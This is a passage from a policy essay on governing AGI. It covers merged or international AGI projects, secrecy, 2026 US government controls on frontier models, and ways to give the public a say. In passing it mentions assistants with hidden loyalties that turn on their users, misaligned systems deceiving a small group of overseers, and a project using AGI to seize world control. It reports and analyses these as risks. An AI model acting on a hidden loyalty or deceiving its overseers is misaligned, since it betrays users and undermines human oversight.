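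Strength may also not be proportional to computing power. A slightly better model might find a flaw that disables its opponents' computers, however many they have. Governments, on the other hand, have armies, police and control of the electricity supply, which the formula leaves out. The formula also doesn't allow for growth. A developer that kept its best model to itself could use it to design a better one, increasing g before anyone else had measured it.

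People must also control the assistants they use. If the assistants run on the developer's computers, the developer can switch them off at the start of a conflict. If people hold the weights but the developer has built in a hidden loyalty, the assistants may turn against their users. People would need computing power controlled by themselves or someone they trust, and independent experts would have to inspect every generation of assistants for hidden loyalties.

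*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) argues that wide distribution is also difficult because the best models need supercomputers to run, each generation needs more expensive hardware, and developers have strong incentives to keep their models to themselves. The essay concludes that distribution probably isn't worth the added risks of misuse and misalignment.

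The gradual plan's author gives it perhaps a 1 to 10 per cent chance of working. The plan probably does nothing to stop people from using their assistants to cause a catastrophe. A reader suggested that, before each release, experts look for especially destructive uses and delay the model until they have developed countermeasures. This would make the plan safer but give somebody the authority to decide when everyone else gets the next model.

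The author would prefer a treaty in which the major countries agree not to build dangerous AI. The gradual plan also needs a treaty, under which developers would have to advance slowly and avoid using AI to improve itself rapidly, and inspectors would have to monitor chips. If one country broke the agreement, the others would need a way to shut down its data centres. Governments able to enforce all this could probably also enforce a pause and avoid the risk of a dangerous release. The gradual plan makes more sense if governments will accept a limit on the speed of AI development but refuse to stop it.

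## Choosing how many AGI projects there should be and who runs them

A government able to enforce limits on AI development could also decide who may build AGI. It could leave the work to several competing companies, as happens now, or merge them into one national project. It could also run a project with its allies, or help set up one that any state may join.

| Arrangement | Racing | Security against theft | Safety effort | Who could seize control |
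|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several companies | Strong unless regulators restrain it | Several targets, unevenly protected | Less time to be careful, but rivals expose one another's faults | A company leader with a long lead, or a head of government working with one |
| One national project | None at home, but foreign rivals may speed up | One well-guarded target that attracts stronger attacks | More time if the lead is long, but few outside checks | The head of government or the project's director |
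| One allied project | None between members, but excluded countries may race | Government protection, but more countries to secure | Members can insist on checks, though decisions are slower | The government with most of the data centres |
| One project open to all | Least, if everyone joins and obeys | Hardest, because rivals are inside | Wide scrutiny, with a risk of deadlock | Whichever states host the chips |

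A well-designed version of any of these may be safer than a bad version of the others.

### Merging the Western projects

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note updated in March 2025, considers what would change if the Western companies became one project.

If American AGI projects were merged into one, no American company would have to hurry to beat another. But teams inside the project might still compete, and regulators could restrain separate companies without merging them. Competition can also reward caution. Companies look for faults in their rivals' systems and publish safety research to appear responsible, and customers may choose a safer product if they can recognise one.

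The effect of a merger on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling every company's chips might lengthen the American lead and leave more time for a pause. But China might merge its own projects in response, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. A merged project would also probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive. And if the government had justified the merger by the need to beat China, it might find a pause politically difficult, however long its lead.

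One project would have fewer systems to guard and more help from the government, but thieves would try harder and sooner to break in. Suppose five companies each have an independent 10 per cent chance of having their best model stolen. The chance of at least one theft is 41 per cent, so merging them improves security only if the single project's chance of theft is lower than that. Forethought expects a merger to do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the means and motive to keep trying. The government could also require very strong security from every company without merging them.

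The clearest drawback of merging AGI projects into one is that it would concentrate power. A merger would remove the competitors best able to discover a secret loyalty in the project's AI, as well as the commercial pressure to sell the best systems to outsiders. It would also tie the project more closely to the government, because a president can work more closely with one project than with five.

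As safeguards, a single AGI project could train the basic model and let many companies adapt it and compete to sell it, and the law could forbid the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But unlike an ordinary company, a monopoly wouldn't go out of business if it stopped selling its product. Only a rule would require it to keep selling, and the government that should punish it for breaking that rule may be its partner.

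Forethought's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. It is more confident that nobody should be very sure a merger would be good. The guess could be wrong if only one project can be made secure, if regulators can't restrain a race between companies, or if China would not speed up much in response. The answer also depends on how one weighs the risks. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10 per cent and says it has not modelled the trade-off. Someone who puts that chance at 50 per cent has more reason to accept a merger that would allow a long pause.

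Some people favour planning a merger of AGI projects now because they think one will happen anyway. As training gets more expensive, fewer companies can afford it. But if AGI cost $1 trillion to develop and brought in $3 trillion, two companies could each develop it, split the revenue and still make a profit. Governments will want to be involved for national security, but they can buy from contractors, as they do with weapons.

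The best argument that one project will end up alone is that an intelligence explosion could give the leader an unbeatable advantage. Forethought suggests making the leader sell other AGI projects the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) used for its best model. This would limit the lead in effective computing power rather than in months, so the rule could still work if progress sped up. Rivals would get models a year behind the leader's if effective computing power grew tenfold in a year, but only about ten weeks behind if it grew 100,000-fold. But the leader would have to keep handing over models just when it had most to gain by refusing.

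### How the first project could decide for everyone

Suppose alignment works and one project builds AGI first. Somebody has to decide whom the AGI obeys, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. The board would then control the AGI and any systems the AGI designs. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if a large enough intelligence explosion follows, the project could become a world government without anyone planning it. It might quickly automate nearly all of the economy, build an army, disarm other countries and prevent them from developing superintelligence. The project would then decide whether to give power back, for example by publishing its model.

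Whether an AGI project could become too powerful for outsiders to restrain depends on how fast the intelligence explosion is, how long it lasts and how little outside help the project needs. A private company is the least likely to become that powerful, because its own government can take it over. A national project has no such authority above it, though other countries could threaten war or stop supplying chip-making equipment. An alliance that included the whole chip supply chain would be even harder to restrain from outside, so its members would need to restrain one another.

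Forethought concludes, with little confidence, that this possibility favours a temporary project run by several democratic governments. Company boards exist to serve shareholders and are untested at governing a country. If one democracy in a coalition became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. Forethought doesn't claim that such a project would be best overall, since it considers only the implications of this one scenario.

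It argues for a coalition of democracies over a project that every country governs, partly because the United States is unlikely to give up so much power. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join an allied project. Finally, going from one ruler to 100 million represented citizens multiplies the number of people with a say by 100 million, while including everyone on Earth multiplies it by only another 80.

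That comparison is too favourable to the coalition, because nine heads of government and a board would run the project, rather than the citizens of the nine democracies. The citizens would have a say only as long as they could vote those leaders out and the leaders couldn't ignore the result.

### Dividing votes, shares and computing power

Forethought's companion note, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026), proposed rules for an allied project with nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. These countries would hire one or more companies to build AGI, pay for much larger training runs than would otherwise happen, and ban frontier training outside the project.

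Votes would be proportional to shares. The United States would have 52 per cent of the shares and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Countries that kept to the rules would get 10 per cent, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent. The United States could therefore win any ordinary vote, but major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI or when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

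The United States' partners could end up depending entirely on the rule that six of the nine founders must agree, which lets any four of them block a decision. Companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23 per cent and only the other shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or about 68 per cent, and could pass the two-thirds threshold alone. The draft treaty attached to the proposal sets out the two-thirds vote but leaves out the founders' rule. A parliament asked to ratify something like this should make sure the rule is in the text.

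The shares would be fixed so that no country could win control by rapidly increasing its population, for example with digital citizens. The problem with giving each country one vote is that around 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States.

Voting rules can't stop a government from sending soldiers to a data centre. Suppose each of the nine founders independently has a 10 per cent chance of wanting to misuse the project. The chance that at least six do, which is enough to satisfy the founders' rule, is about 1 in 16,000. But if the country with the data centres can seize them, it can misuse the project alone, and the chance that it will want to is 10 per cent.

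The proposal therefore puts half of the project's computing power outside the United States. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches that shut down the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, so that unlocking them would require two-thirds of the founders.

These measures would make a seizure harder, but they have gaps. The split covers only the project's own chips, and a government breaking the treaty could also take chips from private companies on its territory. American companies own most of the world's AI computing power. A running model needs usable weights in its chips' memory, where whoever controls the building might be able to copy them. A leader who could use the kill switches alone could also threaten to stop the whole project unless the others gave in.

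If countries outside the project did not train models above a set size without permission, they would receive some of the profits, cheap access to AI and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all trade related to AI. These terms would give outsiders a reason not to steal the model or attack the data centres, provided they believed the promise.

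The United States would gain money, researchers and a more secure supply of chips from an international project. Its allies could also threaten to withhold chip-making machines, though Forethought admits that such demands are far outside present politics and would become plausible mainly if leaders thought AGI was close. Forethought tentatively calls an international project the most desirable feasible option, whereas in an earlier note it leaned against merging the Western companies. These positions are consistent if sharing control between countries removes enough of the danger of a single project, but Forethought still lists concentration of power among its main worries in the newer note.

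Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes two less drastic ideas. One is to restrict only the most dangerous AI abilities, above all the ability to do AI research, and leave companies free to develop helpful ones such as forecasting. The other is for the United States to pause frontier development for a month once AI reaches an agreed threshold, and call other countries together to draft treaties. A month is very little time to draft treaties. The UN's founders prepared for years before they met to finish its charter, and that meeting alone took two months.

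### Lessons from Intelsat and CERN

The proposal for an allied project copies Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes its history. President Kennedy committed the United States to a global system in May 1961, weeks after the Soviet Union put the first man in space. In August 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the world by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

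Countries had votes in proportion to their expected use of the system. The United States began with 60.1 per cent, and the agreements guaranteed that it would always have more than half. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 per cent on top of the American votes, which required some European support. On budgets, contracts and a few other matters, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly that share, so the Europeans could only delay these decisions. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

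The United States could have built the network alone. It wanted partners because it was competing with the Soviet Union for influence in poorer countries, and because the likely alternative was a monopoly run by the telephone company AT&T, whose planned system needed expensive ground stations and would mainly have served rich countries. The American government pushed for a different type of satellite that worked with simpler stations. An international project can therefore affect what kind of technology gets built, as well as who owns it.

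The allies accepted American dominance of Intelsat because the first agreements were temporary. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share of the vote at 40 per cent, and the American company that had managed the system began to hand over management to Intelsat itself. This gives some reason to hope that a dominant country will give up control on schedule.

But it may not happen with AGI. Everyone had expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, and no satellite network could disarm the countries that shared it. The draft AGI treaty would put off permanent arrangements until 2045 or five years after AGI, whichever came first. If an intelligence explosion happened in those five years, the United States might no longer need its partners' agreement. The partners have the most bargaining power before AGI exists, while the United States still depends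 on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for its chips. They should therefore settle the important rules before the project starts.

AGI would also have much greater military value than communications satellites, which makes governments less willing to share it. Governments developed much of the early satellite technology, whereas companies own nearly all the chips used for AI. Intelsat gradually lost its near-monopoly to regional satellites and undersea cables, and its members privatised it in 2001. An AGI project that banned its competitors might never face such competition.

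CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a more equal model. Twelve European states founded it in 1954. Each member state has one vote in CERN's council and contributes according to its national income. CERN does no military work, and its convention requires it to publish its results.

Under CERN's voting rule, the United States would have one vote in nine in the allied project while supplying half of the data centres, so it would almost certainly refuse to join. CERN has managed without American membership, but an AGI project without American chips would start far behind. CERN publishes its research so that everyone can use it, but publishing a dangerous model could give anyone access to it. Forethought also objects that people will use AGI mainly for commerce, not science. No member of CERN can take its 27-kilometre particle collider for itself, but a member of an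 AGI project could take a copy of the model, because the weights of one as large as Kimi K3 would fit on a portable disk.

A project open to all states, perhaps under the United Nations, would have the strongest claim to speak for humanity. If China joined and kept to the rules, it could also do more than the other arrangements to end the race. But the permanent members of the Security Council might block one another's decisions, and the democracies would have to make concessions to authoritarian governments. Security would also be difficult. One reader of the forum version of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* argued that even a smaller international project might be unable to stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone could make it undesirable. A worldwide body seems better suited to inspecting data centres and sharing income than to holding the weights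 of a superintelligence.

### Public ownership, and the objection to any central project

The moral case for public ownership starts with AI's training data, which includes books, research, pictures and conversations that people have produced over centuries. If AGI comes out of everyone's work, private owners have a weak claim to keep all the gains. Public owners could use it to tackle disease and poverty or improve education even when that isn't profitable, and could ensure access for people who can't pay.

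This is a good argument for sharing the income and giving the public a say, but a weaker one for state management, because the officials who run a publicly owned AGI are as few as the executives who run a private one. Ownership can also be spread without a state monopoly. A company could sell shares widely in many countries, under a treaty that protected foreign shareholders from confiscation. This would limit its managers only if the company's own rules gave those shareholders real power.

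A more basic objection applies to any single project, even a well-intentioned one. If one organisation becomes strong enough to overrule everybody else, every other country, company and person depends on its goodwill. They can no longer refuse what it does, even if they like it. The philosopher Philip Pettit understands freedom as not being subject to another's arbitrary power, and on that view a slave with a kind master is still not free. A project that gained the power to dominate the world before most people had heard of it would also not have gained influence the way people normally do, by persuading others or selling them something they want.

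Good intentions may not last once a project's director no longer needs other people's cooperation and can ignore their complaints. A large coalition with the informed support of its citizens would be more legitimate, but citizens can hardly give that support to something that happens within a few months.

Two or three projects would ease this problem, since each could object to what the others did, though they might also collude. The objection doesn't rule out a central project if every alternative is likely to end in catastrophe, but it does mean that anyone proposing such a project should have to show they have looked hard for an alternative.

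### Building AGI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued in April 2025 that keeping AGI secret would make both misalignment and concentration of power more likely. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he predicted that the first company to build AGI would hide it for months while using it to build stronger systems. He expected the company to hide it because it would fear a public backlash and would not want competitors to race harder.

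Only a few dozen people would then be checking whether the AI was safe, and an even smaller group of executives and White House officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo expects a company to tell the president even if its leaders want power for themselves, because otherwise a whistleblower could get the project shut down. A president who already knew and approved would be more likely to treat the whistleblower as a traitor. A misaligned system might fool such a small group, and an aligned one would give the group unprecedented power.

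Kokotajlo used to think openness was dangerous because it would intensify the race. He changed his mind after concluding that companies and countries were already racing about as hard as they could, and that the Chinese government would find out anyway. Secrecy of this kind mainly keeps information from the people who are supposed to supervise the project, as when the Manhattan Project hid the atomic bomb from Congress but failed to hide it from Stalin.

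He wants companies to publish what their best internal models can do, but not the weights. They would also publish a written argument that the models are safe, which employees could criticise in public. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get closely monitored access to every model in internal use. The same few people would still make the decisions, but thousands of others could find mistakes and object.

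Some readers doubted that rivals would gain as little as Kokotajlo thinks. American companies probably can't spy on one another as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so a published result could show rivals which line of research works and help them raise money for it. This is a real drawback of publishing, especially publishing how a company trained a model rather than what the model can do. A legislature could require companies to publish test results and safety arguments but let them keep their methods private. Such a law is more urgent than it was in 2025 because Anthropic and OpenAI have powerful unreleased models.

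### What governments did in 2026

Governments took a much larger part in controlling AI in 2026, mostly by way of the executive and not the legislature.

On 2 June, Donald Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026). Scientific American's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* reports that the order asks companies to share new frontier models with the government for up to 30 days before releasing them more widely. The order calls this voluntary and says it creates no licensing requirement. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, pointed out that the president could not lawfully have created one without a new law or existing legal authority.

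Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used its existing power over exports to restrict Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Kerry (2026) explains in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* that the department told the company to deny foreign nationals access to them. The public lost access to both models. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review of the security concerns.

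At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it shared with officials. The administration approved a broad launch in July. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI also began to need government approval for which organisations get their models early, a choice the companies used to make themselves. The White House says taking part is voluntary.

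*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that no company can treat such requests as optional after what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had already reached much the same conclusion in June.

These measures moved power from companies to the president. They showed that a government can still make a leading AI company withdraw a product within days, which is some reassurance to people who fear that companies will soon be beyond control. But officials made the decisions without a vote in Congress, and the administration finished its framework in August without publishing it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that outsiders still didn't know in October which models the framework covered, or whether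 it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments. The Center's article, also by Conner, describes a possible abuse in which a president secretly approves his own party's national committee for early access to a new model before an election and refuses the other party's.

The article still supports a limited version of this power. It proposes that Congress let the president restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a right for Congress to overrule the decision. The government could then act quickly in an emergency without giving the president sole control over how the power is used.

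The withdrawal also affected America's allies. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the American approach volatile, and Kerry describes how other countries increasingly want AI that they control themselves. A country that can lose access overnight has a stronger reason to build its own model or demand a share in a joint project. The controls may therefore unintentionally increase the number of AGI projects in the long run.

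China also drafted export controls on AI technology in 2026. These would give Chinese officials more say over what the country's developers may take abroad. Officials could use them to restrict open-weight models, so people elsewhere who rely on Chinese models to limit the power of American companies would also be depending on the Chinese government.

The United States limited Chinese developers' remote use of advanced chips rented in other countries' data centres. These limits could reduce racing by lengthening the American lead, but only if American companies use the extra time to be careful. The limits also give American officials more control over who may use chips in other countries, and could weaken the Chinese developers whose open models compete with OpenAI's and Anthropic's, so they do not spread power. A legislator who supports the limits for national security reasons could partly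 offset this effect by funding open models at home.

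## Giving the public a say in decisions about AGI

In 2026, company leaders and government officials decided which frontier models to build and who could use them, and they seldom asked the public first. Proposals to give the public a say cover different decisions, and a method that suits one may not suit another.

| Decision | Who mostly makes it now | What say the public has had |
|---|---|---|
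| Whether to build AGI | Company leaders and their investors | Opinion polls and open letters |
| How fast to go | Company leaders, and governments when they intervene | Polls, and local votes on data centres |
| What values and limits an AI has | Company staff | Surveys and discussions that companies can ignore |
| Who benefits | Shareholders and legislatures | Ordinary elections |

A yes-or-no vote could settle whether to build AGI, but not how a model should answer thousands of questions about religion or war. A few dozen citizens with time to study could give good advice on those questions, but they would have a weaker claim to decide for everyone whether AGI should exist.

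### Asking permission before building AGI

In *AGI and Democracy* (2023), an essay for a workshop series at Harvard's Ash Center, Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal argue that democracies should decide whether they want AGI before anyone builds it. Lazar is a philosopher, and Pascal worked on AI policy in the Biden White House.

Lazar and Pascal start from the principle that in a democracy the people are sovereign and govern together as equals. AGI could change economies, politics and communities more than any earlier invention. It isn't inevitable, so building it is a choice, and at present a few people at very few companies are making that choice. Safety rules are necessary, but they cover how to build AGI once someone has already decided to build it. Lazar and Pascal therefore want a democratic "greenlight" as well as guardrails.

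They point to human cloning as a technology that societies chose to hold back. The example shows that restraint is possible, but cloning was much easier to give up than AGI would be, because cloning a person would bring a company little profit and an army no advantage.

Even if the public said yes, Lazar and Pascal would not leave AGI development to companies that merely ask for people's views. Whoever invites input also decides which questions are open, and once investors have put tens of billions of dollars into a company, its agenda will follow their interests. They want a strong publicly funded developer to work alongside the private ones.

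They also think a perfectly safe AGI could end democracy. If AGI were better than people at designing and enforcing rules, schools, workplaces and government agencies would have good reason to let it do so. People might then let it choose which problems to work on and eventually set society's priorities. Human supervisors would not be much protection, since people who oversee automated systems are bad at stepping in when it matters.

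Many people already seem open to this. In discussions that the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project ran around the world in 2025, 58 per cent of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives. The project's *Democracy and AI* also reports that 28 per cent thought an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome. A public vote could therefore approve the transfer of power that Lazar and Pascal fear. This is a reason to make any such vote repeatable and to ensure that humans keep the means to reverse its result.

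Electricity and the internet spread over decades, which gave legislatures time to respond. AGI may spread faster, so the fact that nobody voted on those technologies beforehand may not be a good reason to forgo a vote on AGI. Deciding when to hold the vote is harder. Lazar and Pascal define AGI as a system that can do any cognitive task at least as well as the median person, but models pass that level in some tasks years before others. A legislature would need a clearer trigger, such as a training run above a certain size or a company's plan to let AI do most of its research. Development is also so far along that a vote now would be about stopping it, which is harder than not starting.

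### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known demand for public consent is the Statement on Superintelligence, published on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. The signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and controllably. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, among them. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reports more than 50,000 signatures.

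Under this wording, even a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe would need public approval. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, described it as simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures, which leaves out the need for public approval.

The statement doesn't specify how to measure public buy-in. It could mean a poll, a referendum or an act of a legislature, and the threshold could be 51 per cent or two-thirds, of Americans or of humanity. The vagueness probably helped people who agree on little else to sign, but a legislator turning the statement into law would have to settle these questions. The ban also wouldn't cover AGI that fell short of superintelligence.

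The institute published its own poll of Americans at the same time. In it, 64 per cent thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, 73 per cent wanted robust regulation, and only 5 per cent supported the status quo of unregulated development (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That overstates the result, because some of the 95 per cent may have been unsure or wanted only light rules.

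### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

An independent poll found similar unease a year later. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a survey of 2,140 American adults in late September. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. Seventy-six per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans said it was too fast. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points, far too small to affect the overall result.

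In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had put the figures at 63 and 2 per cent, with 16 per cent unsure. The wording of the question differed between the two polls, but together they suggest a stable majority.

It's less clear what the majority would give up. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten adults consider it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half say the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. The poll let people rate every aim highly, but a government would sometimes have to choose between them.

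Many people also distrust the politicians who would do the choosing. Only 31 per cent approved of Trump's handling of AI, and 39 per cent trusted neither party to do a good job. These findings give some support to methods that don't depend on parties.

### How companies have asked about values

In 2023, Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project on Collective Constitutional AI, an experiment in having the public help write an AI model's rules. They recruited about 1,000 Americans, who used a website called Polis to submit more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes on one another's statements. Polis grouped people who voted alike, and the researchers kept statements with wide support across the groups. They then merged duplicates, rewrote the remaining statements as principles and trained a small model to follow them.

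About half of the ideas in the public's list overlapped with the principles Anthropic's staff had written. The public's list put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. The model trained on it was about as capable as one trained on the company's list, and showed less social bias in tests. Anthropic later added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the principles for its Claude 3 models. This change is small, but it is one of the few that anyone can trace from members of the public to a model that millions of people used.

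In 2023, OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic input. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. The winners built prototypes, and several found that people's opinions changed often, sometimes from day to day. A single consultation may therefore be a poor guide to what people will want a year later.

OpenAI used some of this experience in 2025 when it consulted the public about its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranking four possible answers to each prompt and explaining their choice. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with people's about 80 per cent of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic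 content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's staff decided which to accept. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company changed its guidelines to make clear that its models may write political content for a broad audience. It did not adopt proposals to allow political content tailored to particular people or to allow erotica.

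OpenAI had a sensible reason to be cautious about tailored material. Participants judged one answer at a time, so they had no occasion to consider what would happen if someone sent a different persuasive message to each of a million voters. But this also shows that OpenAI held the power. It chose the prompts, wrote the answers and made the final decision, and it didn't ask participants whether the finished proposals reflected their views. It also says that it is less likely to accept changes to rules higher in its hierarchy, so the public had the most influence over the least important rules.

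### Citizens' assemblies and global dialogues

A citizens' assembly gives a small group much more time to think. In November 2025 the AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held one for French-speaking Switzerland. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen people. Of these, 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 were willing to take part. The organisers drew 40 members from them in a lottery weighted so that the group would match the population in age, sex, education and political views.

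The weighting helped by reducing the share of university graduates from 49 per cent of the volunteers to 38 per cent of the members. But it couldn't do much about the low response. Only about one in 40 of the people who got a letter volunteered, and those who spend two weekends discussing AI may differ from their neighbours in ways that no questionnaire records.

Members spent the first day learning about AI and the second questioning experts and listing problems. On the third they chose five main issues, and on the fourth they wrote and voted on 20 proposals. They summed up their attitude as "AI, good servant, bad master" and wanted limits on AI systems' power to make decisions by themselves. They also asked for a federal AI office, an independent body to audit AI, and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses.

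The members made no proposal about whether anyone should build AGI, although they were free to choose their own issues. In the earlier questionnaire, 63 per cent of respondents were very or extremely worried that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. The members may have thought the matter was beyond Switzerland's control. Their proposals aren't binding, since the centre offers them as a basis for further discussion. An assembly would have more influence if a parliament promised beforehand to debate and vote on its proposals, and to give reasons for rejecting any.

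Some organisers try to reach many more people. The Collective Intelligence Project held six rounds of its Global Dialogues in 2025, with more than 10,000 participants from over 70 countries, using AI to translate and guide the discussions. The project says Meta, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes, among others, used the results to question their assumptions and decide what to test. It also says its tests influenced how companies adjusted their models, but does not name any model whose behaviour changed as a result.

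Tests may still be the most useful product of these exercises. In one project, about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives helped write 107 criteria for political bias in AI, with more than 70 per cent agreement across the groups. Anyone with access to a model can apply such criteria and publish the results, even if the company dislikes them.

### Binding votes on data centres

Voters have made binding decisions about one part of AI development, the data centres. On 3 November 2026, communities in ten American states voted on 41 local measures about them. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, finds that 40 of the results favoured limits. Of those 40, 31 had legal force and nine were only advisory.

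Voters passed five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, all three in Maine. They also refused to rezone land for data centres in Wilmington, Ohio. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of large developments.

These votes were about the local effects of data centres, not AGI, so even someone who wants AGI as soon as possible could vote against a data centre next door. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists people's worries as electricity and water use, noise and the loss of land. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports anger over utility costs and pollution.

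The votes also control very little of what AI companies do. A company that can't build in one town can try another town, state or country. Existing data centres keep running, and no local ballot determines what a company trains in them, which values it gives the model or whether it keeps the model for itself.

Single sites can be large, though. Any development above $450 million on a former car factory site in Janesville, Wisconsin, now needs voters' approval. According to Ballotpedia (2026), a developer had proposed an $8 billion campus there with a capacity of 800 megawatts. That is about two-fifths of the power OpenAI was using for its computing at the end of 2025.

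Many such refusals could slow AI down. MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures* (2026) warns that the effect on AI capacity could be substantial. Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (2026) argues that city limits matter far less than state bans would. Canary Media reported earlier in the year that at least 11 states were considering a pause in construction. A wide ban on new data centres might slow progress but also concentrate power further, because companies that already own data centres would keep them while newcomers would have nowhere to build.

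### Combining the wishes of billions

Some critics doubt that humanity could direct AGI even if its makers wanted it to, because nobody has a trusted method for combining the wishes of billions of people. The problem appears even with three groups of voters. Suppose each group contains a third of the voters, and they rank three AGI policies as follows.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
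|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stop | Slow down | Full speed |
| B | Slow down | Full speed | Stop |
| C | Full speed | Stop | Slow down |

Group C thinks a country should either try to win the race or stop, and that slowing down would let a rival win. Two-thirds of voters prefer stopping to slowing down, two-thirds prefer slowing down to full speed, and two-thirds prefer full speed to stopping, so whichever option the government chooses, a majority would prefer a different one.

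The order of voting then decides the result. If people first choose between stopping and slowing down, stopping wins but then loses to full speed. If they first choose between slowing down and full speed, slowing down wins but then loses to stopping. Whoever sets the order can get any of the three policies.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that better voting rules can't remove every problem of this kind. With three or more options, no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking can always meet four modest conditions:

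- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always prevails.

But the cycle disappears if everyone places the options on a line from slow to fast and likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. The favourite of the median voter, who has half of the others on each side, then beats every alternative. Group C doesn't fit this pattern, but it may be small in practice. If most Americans do fit it, AP-NORC's figures imply that the median American wants AI to develop more slowly than it does now, but they don't show how much more slowly.

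The lack of a perfect method for combining people's wishes also doesn't justify letting a company decide, because its leaders don't have one either and they count fewer people's wishes. The objection is much stronger against a plan to give a superintelligence a complete set of values forever, where a small flaw in the method could do permanent harm, than against a vote on one limit or budget, which people can hold again if the result turns out badly.

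Even a good method for consulting the public would be useless if the people who control the AI ignored the result, and a company's pledge to follow the public's decision may not bind it. A legislature that wants the public to decide something therefore has to write the public's decision into law while it can still enforce that law.

### Protecting minorities

Counting support within each group as well as overall, as Polis does, is one safeguard against a majority that turns AGI on everyone else. Suppose 80 per cent of people belong to one group and 20 per cent to another. A proposal with 90 per cent support in the large group and 10 per cent in the small one has 74 per cent support overall. In an ordinary vote, it would beat a rival with 70 per cent support in both groups. If organisers instead multiply the support in the two groups, the first proposal scores 0.09 and the rival wins with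 0.49.

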